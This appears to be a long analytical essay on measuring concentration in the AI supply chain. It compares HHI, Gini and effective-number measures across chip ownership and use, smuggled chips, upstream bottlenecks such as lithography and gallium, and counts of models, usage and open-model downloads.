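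A published Gini coefficient is more useful if the publisher also states N, because N × (1 − G) gives another effective number, the one that corresponds to the Hall-Tideman index. This number correctly rises from 3.4 for the five firms to 4.5 after the hundred entrants arrive.

### The case of 740 hardware companies

Cen and colleagues report both kinds of measure for their network of the AI supply chain, and the results differ widely. For this analysis, they kept only established relationships between companies from November 2022 to October 2026, and examined investment, provision (one company supplying another) and three groups of topics separately. The computing and hardware group contains 740 companies.

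| Part of the network | Companies | Gini | Share of top tenth | HHI | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 3,677 | 0.835 | 80.0% | 200 | 51.0 |
| Investment | 2,020 | 0.780 | 72.8% | 120 | 83.1 |
| Provision | 1,705 | 0.831 | 79.2% | 250 | 39.7 |
| Computing and hardware | 740 | 0.881 | 85.5% | 540 | 18.4 |
| Data | 559 | 0.764 | 71.1% | 260 | 38.2 |
| Models | 1,204 | 0.873 | 84.6% | 360 | 27.6 |

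These companies' shares are fractions of all documented relationships, counted month by month. In the wider dataset, Microsoft and OpenAI have an investment link in 48 different months. The figures therefore partly measure publicity, since a partnership that stays in the news counts for far more than a supply contract the press mentions once.

Cen and colleagues conclude that the supply chain is "highly concentrated across metrics". The Gini coefficient of 0.881 shows that relationships in computing and hardware are very unequally distributed, with 74 companies holding about 85 per cent of them. But the HHI is 540, which is equivalent to about 18 companies with equal shares and less than a third of the US agencies' 1,800-point threshold for a highly concentrated market. The data therefore support the claim that a small minority of the companies hold most of the links, but not that only a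 few companies do.

The researchers try to address this gap by comparing the HHI with the value it would have if all companies had equal shares. The actual HHI is about 72 times as high for the whole network and about 40 times as high for computing and hardware. But this makes the result depend on the number of companies again, so the multiple is another measure of inequality. A hundred new companies with negligible shares would raise it even if the leaders lost nothing.

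The number of companies in this network is also somewhat arbitrary, because Cen and colleagues dropped actors that appeared fewer than three times. If a looser rule had added another 740 hardware companies with almost no links, the Gini coefficient would have risen from 0.88 to about 0.94, while the HHI would have stayed at about 540. The published Gini coefficient converts to an effective number of 740 × 0.119, or about 88 companies, which hardly suggests control by a few.

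By the Gini coefficient, the least concentrated part of the network is data. By the HHI, it is investment, whose effective number is more than twice as high. The trend is ambiguous too. Cen and colleagues report that the Gini coefficient, the top tenth's share and the effective number have all trended roughly upwards since late 2022, and conclude that concentration is rising. But a higher effective number means less concentration. Their figures suggest that links have become more unequal across a growing population while the HHI has fallen.

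None of this shows that AI hardware is competitive. If the calculation credits each link to both companies, even a company involved in every link would have only half the total, and the HHI could hardly exceed 2,500. The network probably also misses many links between chipmakers and their own suppliers, because the searches started from model developers. By contrast, Akimitsu's figures show that a single firm does close to 90 per cent of the advanced packaging for AI accelerators, and that the HHI for that part of the industry is 8,100. The link-based HHI is a poor guide to market power, and a high Gini coefficient for the same links does not correct this.

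### When a source reports only "others"

Published market-share data often list a few leading firms separately and combine the rest. Du Pisanie notes that secrecy laws prevent statistical offices from publishing figures for individual firms, and companies' own secrecy has a similar effect on AI data. Analysts then can't calculate the exact HHI, but they can calculate the lowest and highest values that the published shares allow.

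Suppose a source gives the three largest firms 30, 15 and 10 per cent, and "others" 45 per cent. The squares of the named shares add up to 900 + 225 + 100 = 1,225. If the others are countless tiny firms, they add almost nothing, so 1,225 is the lower bound.

The upper bound assumes that the remainder is split among as few firms as possible. None of these can be larger than the third firm, or the source would have named it among the top three, so the most concentrated possibility is four firms with 10 per cent each and one with 5. Together they add 4 × 100 + 25 = 425. The HHI therefore lies between 1,225 and 1,650, which corresponds to an effective number of firms between 6.1 and 8.2.

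A common mistake is to treat "others" as one firm. This adds 45² = 2,025 points and gives an HHI of 3,250, which wrongly places the market far above the 1,800 threshold. That figure is justified only if the source doesn't say that the firms it names are the largest, since a single unnamed firm could then hold the whole 45 per cent.

Knowing how many other firms there are raises the lower bound. Nine firms contribute least when their shares are equal, at 5% each. They then add 9 × 5² = 225, so the HHI is at least 1,450.

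Missing small firms are a minor problem for the HHI but can make an entropy figure almost meaningless. In the same example, the effective number of firms calculated from entropy is 7.0 if the remaining firms are as concentrated as possible and 77 if they are a thousand equal firms, and it keeps rising as more firms are added.

### Adjusting the HHI for shared ownership

All these formulas treat the actors as independent. In 1986, Bresnahan and Salop introduced a version of the HHI that adjusts for shared ownership, usually called the modified HHI. Salop and O'Brien (2000) developed a more general framework in *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership*. Hemphill (2023) explains that an owner with stakes in two rivals may induce one firm to maximise a weighted average of both firms' profits instead of only its own.

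Take two firms, A and B, with market shares a and b. Suppose that A's managers value each dollar of B's profit at w dollars of their own, and B's managers value A's profit at v. In the standard model behind the index, each firm chooses how much to sell, and the price depends on total sales. Selling one more unit brings A some revenue but lowers the price of everything sold. An independent A would consider only the loss on its own sales, but a linked A also counts a fraction w of B's loss. At its best level of output:

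(price − A's cost) / price = (a + w × b) / ε

Here cost means the cost of one more unit, shares are fractions, and ε is the percentage by which demand falls when the price rises by 1 per cent. B's margin is (b + v × a) / ε by the same reasoning. Weighting each margin by the firm's market share and adding them gives:

average margin = (a² + b² + (w + v) × a × b) / ε

Without any ties, the top line is just the HHI. The last term is the adjustment, so:

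adjusted HHI = HHI + (w + v) × a × b

If w and v are both 1, each firm cares about the other's profits as much as its own, and the result is (a + b)² = 1, the score of a monopoly.

The weights depend on who owns and who controls each firm. AlixPartners' *A Simple Index of Common Ownership* (2019) gives the general formula, in which w is one sum divided by another. The numerator adds up each investor's share of control over A multiplied by their financial stake in B. The denominator is the same sum calculated with their stakes in A.

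Suppose A has 60 per cent of the market and B has 40, for an HHI of 5,200. An investor who owns all of A buys a non-voting 20 per cent stake in B. A's managers then give B's profits a weight of w = 0.2, while B's managers still ignore A's profits, so v = 0. The adjustment is 0.2 × 60 × 40 = 480, and the adjusted HHI is 5,680.

Now suppose the stake carries 20 per cent of the votes and influence is proportional to votes. If one other person owns the remaining 80 per cent of B, then v = (0.2 × 1) / (0.2² + 0.8²) = 0.29, and the adjusted HHI is about 6,390. If thousands of small shareholders own the 80 per cent instead, their squared stakes add almost nothing to the denominator, so the weight v is close to 5 and the adjusted HHI is about 17,700.

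This last figure is well above 10,000, the score for a complete monopoly. Truth on the Market's *Lowering the Barriers to Entry to the Common Ownership Debate* (2018) also points out that the adjusted index can exceed that score. This is logical in one respect, because somebody who controls B but receives only a fifth of its profits would gladly ruin B to help A. But the formula assigns almost total control to a 20 per cent stake merely because the other shareholders are small. *Cross Ownership by Institutional Investors* (2019), a presentation to the New York State Bar Association, says that economists know how to analyse shared ownership in theory but do not know very well how to measure control.

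Critics also dispute the use of the index to show that shared ownership raises prices. The leading study, by Azar, Schmalz and Tecu, compared fares with the adjusted index on American airline routes from 2001 to 2014 and concluded that shared ownership had raised fares by 3 to 7 per cent. O'Brien, who helped to develop the framework, argued with Keith Waehrer in 2017 that such comparisons can mislead because market shares are part of the index. If one airline's costs fall on a route, it may cut its fares and win passengers. Fares and the index would then both change without any action by shareholders.

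Hemphill's definition of common ownership leaves out firms whose products complement each other, but a cloud company that invests in an AI laboratory is often both its rival and its supplier. The adjusted HHI captures the weaker incentive to compete for customers, but not the supplier's power to withhold computing or the possibility that its stake leads it to charge the laboratory less.

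## Measuring compute and the supply chain behind it

Compute, the computing capacity used to train and run AI models, is easier to measure than most of what people want to know about AI. A few companies design nearly all the chips, and most of them report their revenue to investors every quarter. The research organisation Epoch AI has used these reports to estimate how many AI chips exist and who owns them. Since September 2026 it has also published estimates of who uses them. Ownership and use differ a great deal because OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their compute.

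### Counting chips and finding their owners

Epoch AI adds different chips together by converting them to H100-equivalents. Nvidia's H100 is rated at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and a chip rated at twice that speed counts as two. The seventh version of Google's AI chip, the tensor processing unit (TPU), counts as about 2.3.

Researchers estimate the number of chips mostly by dividing revenue by price. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales starts from Nvidia's revenue from AI computing, which was $102.3 billion in the financial year to January 2025. It splits this between chip models using the company's comments to investors, then divides each part by an estimated average price. Google doesn't sell TPUs on the open market, so Epoch AI instead estimates what Google pays Broadcom, which supplies them.

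Figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, provide a partial check on Epoch AI's model. He said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation, excluding China. The model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The two differences nearly cancel in a simple count, but a Blackwell chip is worth about 2.5 H100s, so Huang's figures imply roughly 850,000 more H100-equivalents than the model's. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the upper bound of most of its 90 per cent intervals is about twice the lower bound.

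Assigning the chips to owners takes more judgement. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for ownership uses several kinds of evidence:

- Nvidia told investors that large cloud companies brought in about half of its data-centre revenue for most of 2025. Estimates from Bloomberg and the research firm Omdia help to divide this between companies.
- Company accounts show total capital spending, which is a check on those estimates. Analysts' figures gave Meta 11 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre sales in 2024. Had that share stayed the same, Nvidia chips would have taken a shrinking part of Meta's investment in 2025, which seemed implausible in the middle of an AI building boom. Epoch AI raised the share to about 13 per cent.
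- CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, publishes the power capacity of its data centres, from which Epoch AI infers the number of chips.
- Google and Amazon get all the chips they designed for themselves. Chinese companies, as a group, get Huawei's output and the chips that Nvidia and AMD made for the Chinese market.

Whatever remains goes into a category called "Other".

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, all American hyperscalers (companies that run very large data centres), together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI puts their share in early 2024 at 63 per cent. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share at about a quarter of the world total, or 5 million H100-equivalents, and that of all Chinese companies together at just over 5 per cent. Google's lead comes from its TPUs. Counting only Nvidia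 chips, Google has about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, fewer than Meta's 1.8 million.

Epoch AI had earlier put the five companies' share at about two-thirds. A correction in its *Changelog* probably explains the difference. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that it had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, once as Oracle's and once under "Other". Removing the duplicates cut the world total from about 21 million to about 20 million H100-equivalents. With the five companies' total at 14.2 million, the correction alone raised their share from 68 to 71 per cent.

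Epoch AI left the first quarter of 2026 out of this series because the data were not final, and the end-2025 shares are already becoming outdated. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, a tenth of all the AI compute sold worldwide up to the end of 2025. Anthropic has ordered $21 billion of TPUs directly from Broadcom, so it will no longer be accurate to count every TPU as Google's.

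### Concentration by owner and by the owner's nationality

On the end-2025 figures, the HHI by owner is between about 1,180 and 1,590. Google has about 25 per cent, Meta about 11.5, and Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle together have 34.5. If those three had equal shares, the five hyperscalers would contribute 1,154 points. If one of the three were as large as Google and another had all the rest, the five would contribute 1,472. CoreWeave, with about 4 per cent, is probably the next largest owner, so all the owners outside the top five add between about 25 and 120 points. Microsoft buys about 21 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre products, Amazon about 9 and Oracle 7 or 8. That split is uneven but far from the extreme case, so the true HHI is probably in the lower half of the range.

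An HHI in this range is equivalent to between six and nine equal owners and falls short of the US agencies' 1,800-point threshold.

Grouping the same chips by the owner's home country gives a much higher HHI. The five hyperscalers, CoreWeave and Elon Musk's xAI, which SpaceX has since bought, are all American and together own about 78 per cent of the chips. The HHI is about 6,100 (78 squared, plus a little for China) if the unidentified owners are all tiny and foreign, and about 9,000 if they are all American. The lower figure is probably closer, since Nvidia attributes 15 per cent of its 2025 data-centre revenue to "sovereign AI" projects, mainly in countries such as Canada, France and Singapore. In both cases, the effective number of countries is below two.

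These figures break chips down by owner, and ownership is only one of the levels of national control that Hawkins and her colleagues distinguish. Epoch AI also assigns ownership informally. Outside investors own part of some xAI data centres, for example, but Epoch AI credits the chips to xAI.

### Estimating who uses the chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers had for research, training and serving customers at the end of 2025. The evidence is much better for some developers than for others.

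| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Its own disclosure of power capacity |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google's chips and a guess at DeepMind's part |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | A rival's estimate of power capacity |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta's chips and a guess at the lab's part |
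| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Analysis of its data centres |

OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts this to a number of chips by assuming that OpenAI added the same mix of chip models each year as Nvidia sold. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents, which is close to the capacity-based estimate.

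The Anthropic figure is less reliable. It relies on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity. But Anthropic reportedly spent only 42 per cent as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic's growth may have come late in the year, or that its chips were cheaper. If compute were proportional to spending, Anthropic would have had about 730,000 H100-equivalents, which is below the published interval.

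Epoch AI estimates Google DeepMind's compute by multiplying the 4.98 million H100-equivalents that Google owned by 69 per cent, the estimated share already installed and running, and then by 46 per cent, the estimated share that DeepMind used. The 46 per cent figure could plausibly be anything from a third to two-thirds. Google has said only that about half of its AI compute serves its cloud business, which includes outside customers and companies using DeepMind's Gemini models. The Meta estimate is similarly uncertain because Meta does not disclose how it divides its chips between its AI lab and the systems that choose posts and advertisements.

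SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval because nearly all of its compute was in two data centres near Memphis, and its parent company has published a lot about them. Even so, the model run in the documentation gives 635,000 H100-equivalents, while Epoch AI announced 615,000. Using the higher figure would lower the HHI among the five developers by only about 8 points.

### One list of users and two very different HHIs

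The five developers had 6.127 million H100-equivalents between them, split 28.4, 25.8, 19.4, 16.3 and 10.0 per cent. The squares of these shares add up to an HHI of about 2,220, which is in the "highly concentrated" range and equivalent to 4.5 developers of equal size.

But these developers used less than half of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The rest went to recommendation systems, smaller developers, image and video generation, scientific models and much else. If the world total was 16 million H100-equivalents, the five had shares of 10.9, 9.9, 7.4, 6.2 and 3.8 per cent, which together contribute only about 325 points.

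The world total is uncertain. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but new chips take time to install. About 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two.

| World total | Five developers' share | Points they contribute | Highest possible HHI if nobody else used more than OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 million | 51% | 578 | 1,240 |
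| 16 million | 38% | 325 | 970 |
| 20 million | 31% | 208 | 810 |

The HHI depends only on the developers' relative sizes, so it changes little when the errors in their compute estimates all go in the same direction. If all five developers were at the bottom of their published 90 per cent intervals, the HHI among them would be about 2,190, and if all were at the top, it would be about 2,250. Errors in opposite directions change it more. The most unequal combination, with DeepMind at the top of its interval and the other four at the bottom, gives an HHI of about 2,810, and the most equal combination gives about 2,060. Both extremes are less likely than the intervals might suggest, because they require several large errors at once.

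The five developers' contribution is much less certain when the shares are of the world total, because the absolute amounts then matter. With a total of 16 million, it ranges from about 155 points at the bottom of the intervals to 680 at the top. Varying the total as well widens the range to 100–1,200. The upper end is hard to believe because it combines a long installation delay with high estimates for Google and Meta, when a long delay would also mean that those two companies had fewer chips running.

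Whether to use 2,220 or 325 depends on the question. The first figure measures how evenly the leading developers are matched with one another. The second measures their shares against the world total, and shows that they did not control the world's AI compute in 2025. The gap may close, since OpenAI's compute quadrupled in 2025 while the world's tripled. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20 per cent of the world's compute and kept growing at that relative pace, they would have about 80 per cent within five years. The calculation is illustrative, and Epoch AI doubts that such growth could continue without dramatic economic changes.

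These results also depend on what Epoch AI counts as a developer's own compute. It includes the chips that cloud companies use to run Anthropic's models for their own customers, because Anthropic pays for them. It leaves out the chips that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's customers, because OpenAI does not pay for them. Including these chips could add up to 25 per cent to OpenAI's total and raise the HHI among the five developers to about 2,330.

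The other decision is whether to count the laboratory's compute or its parent company's. Google could move chips from advertising to Gemini, so a study of potential power might credit Google and Meta with all the compute they use themselves. By Epoch AI's median estimates, this would give Google about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, well ahead of OpenAI, and Meta about 1.8 million. The five companies would then contribute about 530 points to the worldwide HHI instead of 325.

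Rental deals can change concentration by user without affecting concentration by owner. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre near Memphis with about 276,000 H100-equivalents. Applied to the end-2025 figures, the deal would raise the HHI among the five users by about 125 points, because it moves compute from the smallest user to one of the larger ones. The HHI by owner would not change, since SpaceX still owns the chips.

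### Smuggled chips, rented chips and real speeds

The ownership shares above leave out chips smuggled into China in breach of American export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents (90 per cent interval 290,000 to 1.6 million) by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total compute. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) had earlier estimated that smuggled chips made up between 1 and 40 per cent of the training capacity China acquired in 2024, with a median of 10 per cent.

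Epoch AI arrived at its figure in two ways. It added up publicly alleged cases of chips leaving legitimate supply chains, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and scaled this up for undetected cases to get a median of 530,000. Two allegations account for most of the cases, one against employees of the server maker Supermicro and the other against Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Epoch AI also multiplied the estimated number of sellers in China by the estimated sales of each, which gave a median of 700,000. The rough agreement between the two results is encouraging, but the first depends heavily on a guess that between 10 and 80 per cent of smuggling is detected.

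Counting smuggled chips changes China's share far more than it changes the HHI. *Weekly*, a newsletter about chips, cites a New York Times report that Chinese companies had about 1.16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 5.8 per cent of the 20 million sold. Including the median estimate of smuggled chips raises that share to about 9 per cent but adds only about 50 points to the HHI by nationality, so the share is a better measure of China's capacity.

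Chinese companies can also rent American chips in data centres outside China, which was legal as of early 2026. The ownership data count these chips under the cloud company that owns them, and Epoch AI's estimates of use cover only the five American developers, so neither dataset shows how much compute Chinese developers have access to.

The H100-equivalent is based on a chip's rated speed. Epoch AI notes that chips also differ in memory and software quality, so the conversion is approximate and works best for training. If, hypothetically, TPUs delivered 20 per cent less than their rating implies relative to other chips, Google's share of the world's compute would be 22 per cent instead of 25. The problem may be greater for Huawei, which has overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI compute in rated speed but perhaps not in actual performance.

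The estimates also don't account for chip retirements or for the time that working chips spend idle. Retirements probably matter little so far, because most of the chips are new.

### Further up the chain

The market for chip design is more concentrated than the ownership of chips. Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives shipments for the last quarter of 2025 in H100-equivalents: 2.96 million from Nvidia, 976,000 from Google, 226,000 from AMD, 221,000 from Amazon and 132,000 from Huawei. These shipments give an HHI of about 4,820, the same as a market with 2.1 designers of equal size.

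The 86 per cent share that Akimitsu gives for the leading supplier would alone contribute about 7,400 points. Much of the difference probably comes from whether the market includes chips that companies make for themselves. Without Google's and Amazon's chips, Nvidia's share of shipments is 89 per cent. This narrower market is roughly the one a start-up faces when it wants to buy chips. A start-up can also rent TPUs from Google, so the broader market is closer to the choice available to developers that rent.

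The other layers for which Akimitsu calculates an HHI between firms are:

- **Cloud infrastructure: 1,410.** Three companies have 63 per cent of revenue.
- **Chip-design software: 2,030.** Three companies have 74 per cent.
- **High-bandwidth memory: 4,174.** This is the fast memory attached to AI chips. The leader has about 57 per cent of a market with three firms, and an HHI of 4,174 implies that the other two have about 22 and 21.
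- **Advanced packaging: 8,100.** TSMC has 90 per cent.
- **Extreme-ultraviolet lithography: 10,000.** ASML is the only supplier.

Gallium production has an HHI of 9,804 across countries, close to the top of the scale. Akimitsu concludes that concentration is modest near the customer and rises steeply towards the raw materials.

No firm dominates the supply of electricity, but a typical new American power plant waits about five years for a grid connection, and plants with a combined capacity of about 2,600 gigawatts are in the queue. Akimitsu gives no HHI for electricity because a low value would wrongly suggest that builders of data centres could easily find another supplier.

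### How good the layer figures are

Akimitsu gives each number one of four grades, and more publishers should do the same. A "measured" value comes from an official statistic or direct count, such as the US Geological Survey's figures for gallium. A "derived" value is calculated from measured ones. A "modelled" value comes from a documented estimate, such as an industry body's figures for cobalt refining. A "proxy" stands in for something else, as cloud revenue does for installed computing capacity.

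The grades describe how a number was produced, not how large its error might be. Epoch AI's ownership data allow a rough test of the cloud proxy. They put concentration among chip owners between 1,180 and 1,590, a range that includes Akimitsu's 1,410 for cloud revenue, so the proxy seems to give about the right level of concentration. But it would be a poor guide to who holds the compute, because Meta has no cloud revenue yet owns more than a tenth of the world's AI chips.

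Some of the HHIs add no information beyond the leading supplier's share. The figures for refining cobalt (6,241), rare earths (8,100) and graphite (8,649) are the squares of China's shares of 79, 90 and 93 per cent, and the packaging figure is the square of TSMC's share. Akimitsu does not add the squared shares of the remaining suppliers, so each figure is a lower bound. The error is small here, at most 100 points when the remaining suppliers hold 10 per cent of the market.

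A more serious objection is that the scale switches from firms to countries on the way up. Akimitsu acknowledges this and argues that a state is the relevant actor for minerals, since an export licence can stop every refiner in the country. That is reasonable for studying the power to cut off supply. But it makes the steep rise in concentration hard to interpret, because the same chips have a much higher HHI by nationality than by owner. Using the home country of each firm throughout gives a flatter pattern:

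| Layer | HHI by firm | HHI by firm's home country |
|---|---|---|
| AI chip ownership | 1,180–1,590 | 6,100–9,000 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 | about 6,600 |
| Advanced packaging | 8,100 | 8,100 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Gallium production | not given | 9,804 |

The memory figure rises because two of the three suppliers, SK Hynix and Samsung, are South Korean. Concentration still increases up the chain, but the highest figure is now less than twice the lowest, rather than six to eight times as high. Counting minerals by firm would probably lower their figures. If ten equal companies shared China's 90 per cent of rare-earth processing, they would contribute only 810 points. The claim that ownership of compute is fairly dispersed while minerals are extremely concentrated therefore depends partly on counting compute by firm and minerals by country.

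### When a bottleneck raises prices and when it stops supply

Two layers with the same HHI can threaten AI developers in different ways. One reason is the input's share of cost, which limits how far a price rise can reach the finished product. If a product has unit cost C and uses a quantity x of an input with price p, a price rise of Δp has this effect:

ΔC / C = (p × x / C) × (Δp / p)

The first bracket is the input's share of cost. If the maker can use less of the input or replace it, the increase will be smaller, so the formula gives an upper limit.

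Gallium makes up a negligible share of a chip's cost, which is why Akimitsu sees the danger in losing the supply rather than in higher prices. But if the share were one thousandth, even a hundredfold price rise would add only about 10 per cent to the cost of a chip, so chipmakers could afford to outbid almost any other buyer for whatever gallium remained on the market. A cut-off would hurt them most if too little were available at any price.

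Akimitsu extends the conclusion to the whole chain, arguing that the threat concerns access to inputs, not their cost. This goes too far, because chips themselves are a large part of the cost of compute. Akimitsu cites an Epoch AI estimate that servers account for 60 per cent of the cost of owning a large AI data centre. By the formula above, a 10 per cent rise in server prices would add 6 per cent to that cost. Epoch AI also puts Nvidia's gross margin on AI chips at around 75 per cent, so buyers pay about four times what the chips cost to produce. Concentration in chip design can therefore affect developers through prices as well as supply.

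The damage from a loss of supply also depends on how quickly others could start producing, which the HHI does not measure. Lithography and gallium have almost the same score, but only ASML makes extreme-ultraviolet machines, whereas gallium is a by-product of refining aluminium ore. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped producing gallium when cheaper Chinese material appeared. Akimitsu cites a study which found that existing aluminium and zinc processing could yield about five times current gallium production if refiners installed recovery equipment. Since China introduced export controls in 2023, companies in several countries have announced projects to do so.

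Akimitsu compares the HHIs for reserves, mining and refining of each mineral to judge whether concentration comes from geology. For graphite they are 1,833, 6,114 and 8,649, and for rare earths 3,394, 5,054 and 8,100. The HHI also rises at each stage for cobalt and copper. China refines most of the world's cobalt but has only about 1 per cent of the reserves. Other countries could in principle build refineries, but each would have to compete with an established producer that can cut its prices. Rare earths and tungsten seem the most troubling, because their substitutes perform much worse or only reduce the amount a manufacturer needs, and new mines and refineries take years to build.

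## Measuring models, their use and the data behind them

Owning chips doesn't guarantee good models or many users, so analysts also measure models directly. They count the models each developer releases and the copies people download, and they measure the traffic those models receive and how long a lead the best model has over its rivals. Whether America or China leads depends on the measure. Even two counts of models differ, though both use Epoch AI's database.

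### Two counts from one database

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 50 notable American models released in 2025 and 30 Chinese ones. Akimitsu finds China ahead in the same year, with 79 of 164 "frontier" models against 68 for the United States.

The main difference is probably the rule for including a model. Epoch AI picks its notable models by hand, using criteria such as record-breaking performance, historical significance or a high number of citations. Akimitsu's sample seems to follow a different rule. It has 30 models for 2022 and 168 for 2024, while Stanford HAI's charts show about 90 notable models for 2022 and 98 for 2024. A fixed threshold for size or training compute would produce this pattern, since few models would have passed it in 2022 and many would have passed it later. It would also include large models that broke no records and that few researchers cite. Chinese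 companies seem to have released many of these, since switching from the notable list to Akimitsu's sample adds 49 models to China's count and only 18 to America's.

Differences in dates and nationality rules may also explain some of the gap. Stanford HAI used a snapshot from February 2026, and Epoch AI keeps adding models from earlier years. Stanford HAI also credits a model to every country where at least one of its authors works, so a joint project can count twice. Akimitsu assigns each model by the nationality of the organisation.

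| Models released in 2025 | Notable models (Stanford HAI) | Frontier models (Akimitsu) |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 95 | 164 |
| American | 50 (53%) | 68 (41%) |
| Chinese | 30 (32%) | 79 (48%) |
| HHI by country | about 3,800 | about 4,040 |
| HHI by developer | about 890 | about 490 |

The HHI by developer for the frontier models is from Akimitsu. The other three HHIs are approximations calculated from the published counts. The lists differ on which country leads but give similar HHIs by country, because the formula depends only on the sizes of the shares. The shares themselves are needed to see which country is ahead.

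The notable list better shows where advances come from, though citations favour developers who publish papers. A list based on size is better for estimating how many organisations can train a large model. Both lists count a flagship model and a minor variant equally. OpenAI had 19 notable models in 2025 and Anthropic had 7, a gap that reflects how often the two companies release models more than how good the models are.

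### Why the HHI is low by developer and high by country

In Akimitsu's sample, the HHI for 2025 is about 490 by developer, equivalent to some 20 equal organisations, but more than eight times as high by country. Splitting a country's output among n equal developers divides its contribution to the HHI by n. If the country's share is S, each developer has S/n, and the squares add up to n × (S/n)² = S²/n. China's 48 per cent and America's 41 per cent contribute about 4,040 points when each country counts as one actor. Since 490 is roughly an eighth of that, each country's models are about as dispersed as if eight equal developers had made them.

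On the notable list, the developer HHI is nearly twice as high, because OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together released 42 of the 95 models. It is still well below the 1,800 threshold.

Akimitsu also reports that the HHI by country rose from 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026. The 2026 figure, which Akimitsu labels provisional, covers only 23 models released up to July. A split of 16, 6 and 1 between three countries gives 5,539. If one model moved from the largest country to the second, the HHI would fall to about 5,200. The rise between 2023 and 2025 is better evidence of a trend, because each of those years had more than a hundred models.

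### Usage, and why one routing service is not the market

A count of releases does not measure whether anyone uses the models. The most convenient public data on usage come from OpenRouter, where the HHI by provider was about 1,150 in July 2026.

These figures describe OpenRouter's customers, who are not typical. Longpre and colleagues decided against using the platform's data in their study of open models. They thought it covered too limited a range of models and users, and was skewed towards models that are not available through an interface elsewhere. The data also excludes ChatGPT use in OpenAI's own app and companies' direct purchases from Anthropic.

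This kind of gap can distort shares badly. Suppose two developers each handle 100 requests. One has a popular service of its own and receives only 5 of them through a router, while the other receives 50 that way. Router data would put their shares at 9 and 91 per cent and the HHI at about 8,350, although their true shares are equal and the true HHI is 5,000.

Measured concentration also depends on whether the unit is usage or revenue. Longpre and colleagues cite earlier research in which closed models had 80 per cent of usage but 95 per cent of revenue, which means they earned nearly five times as much per unit of usage as open ones. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, notes that the Chinese company Moonshot set the model's price at half that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. If the two models handled equal numbers of tokens (words or pieces of words), Anthropic would take two-thirds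 of their combined revenue. Revenue is the more natural unit for studying market power. Tokens more closely reflect how much work the models do, although a model that reasons at length uses more tokens for the same task.

Calculating an HHI for the whole market would require comparable figures for each model developer's traffic through its own apps, direct sales and cloud partners. Until model developers publish those figures, it seems best to treat OpenRouter as evidence only about software developers who can switch models easily. Its low HHI suggests that these customers have real alternatives, but it can't show whether an office that has built its work around one assistant has any.

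### Downloads of open models

Download records are more complete, but they cover only open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Most developers share these models on the website Hugging Face. Longpre and colleagues, several of whom work for Hugging Face, obtained its full history of weekly downloads from June 2020 to August 2025.

Raw download counts are a poor measure of use, so the team counted at most one download per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads in total. Automated software also keeps downloading old models. For example, vLLM, a program for running models, downloads a small model called OPT-125M during its routine tests, though hardly anybody uses that model. For many results, the team therefore counted only downloads of models that were less than a year old when downloaded.

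The results show that concentration fell and then partly recovered. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40 to 60 per cent of downloads. In 2021, the HHI started at around 3,000 by developer and 6,000 by country. (The paper swaps these two values, which must be a mistake, since grouping developers into countries can't lower an HHI.) Concentration fell steeply after the release of the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022 brought in thousands of hobbyists, who adapted it to particular artistic styles. It began to rise again in 2025, when the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen increased their share of downloads. Together they had 14 per cent in the year to August 2025.

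Among models created in that year, China had 17.1 per cent of downloads and the United States 15.8 per cent. Over the whole period, America was far ahead, with 27.5 per cent against China's 6.3. But most of the recent downloads belong to no country in the data. Unaffiliated users account for 33.8 per cent and international or online groups for another 23.8 per cent. An HHI by country depends heavily on what one does with them:

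- Treating them as a large number of tiny countries gives about 570.
- Treating each category as one country gives about 2,280.
- Leaving both out of the total gives about 3,160.

None of these is clearly right. The last is probably the most useful for comparing states, as long as the publisher says that it covers only 42 per cent of downloads.

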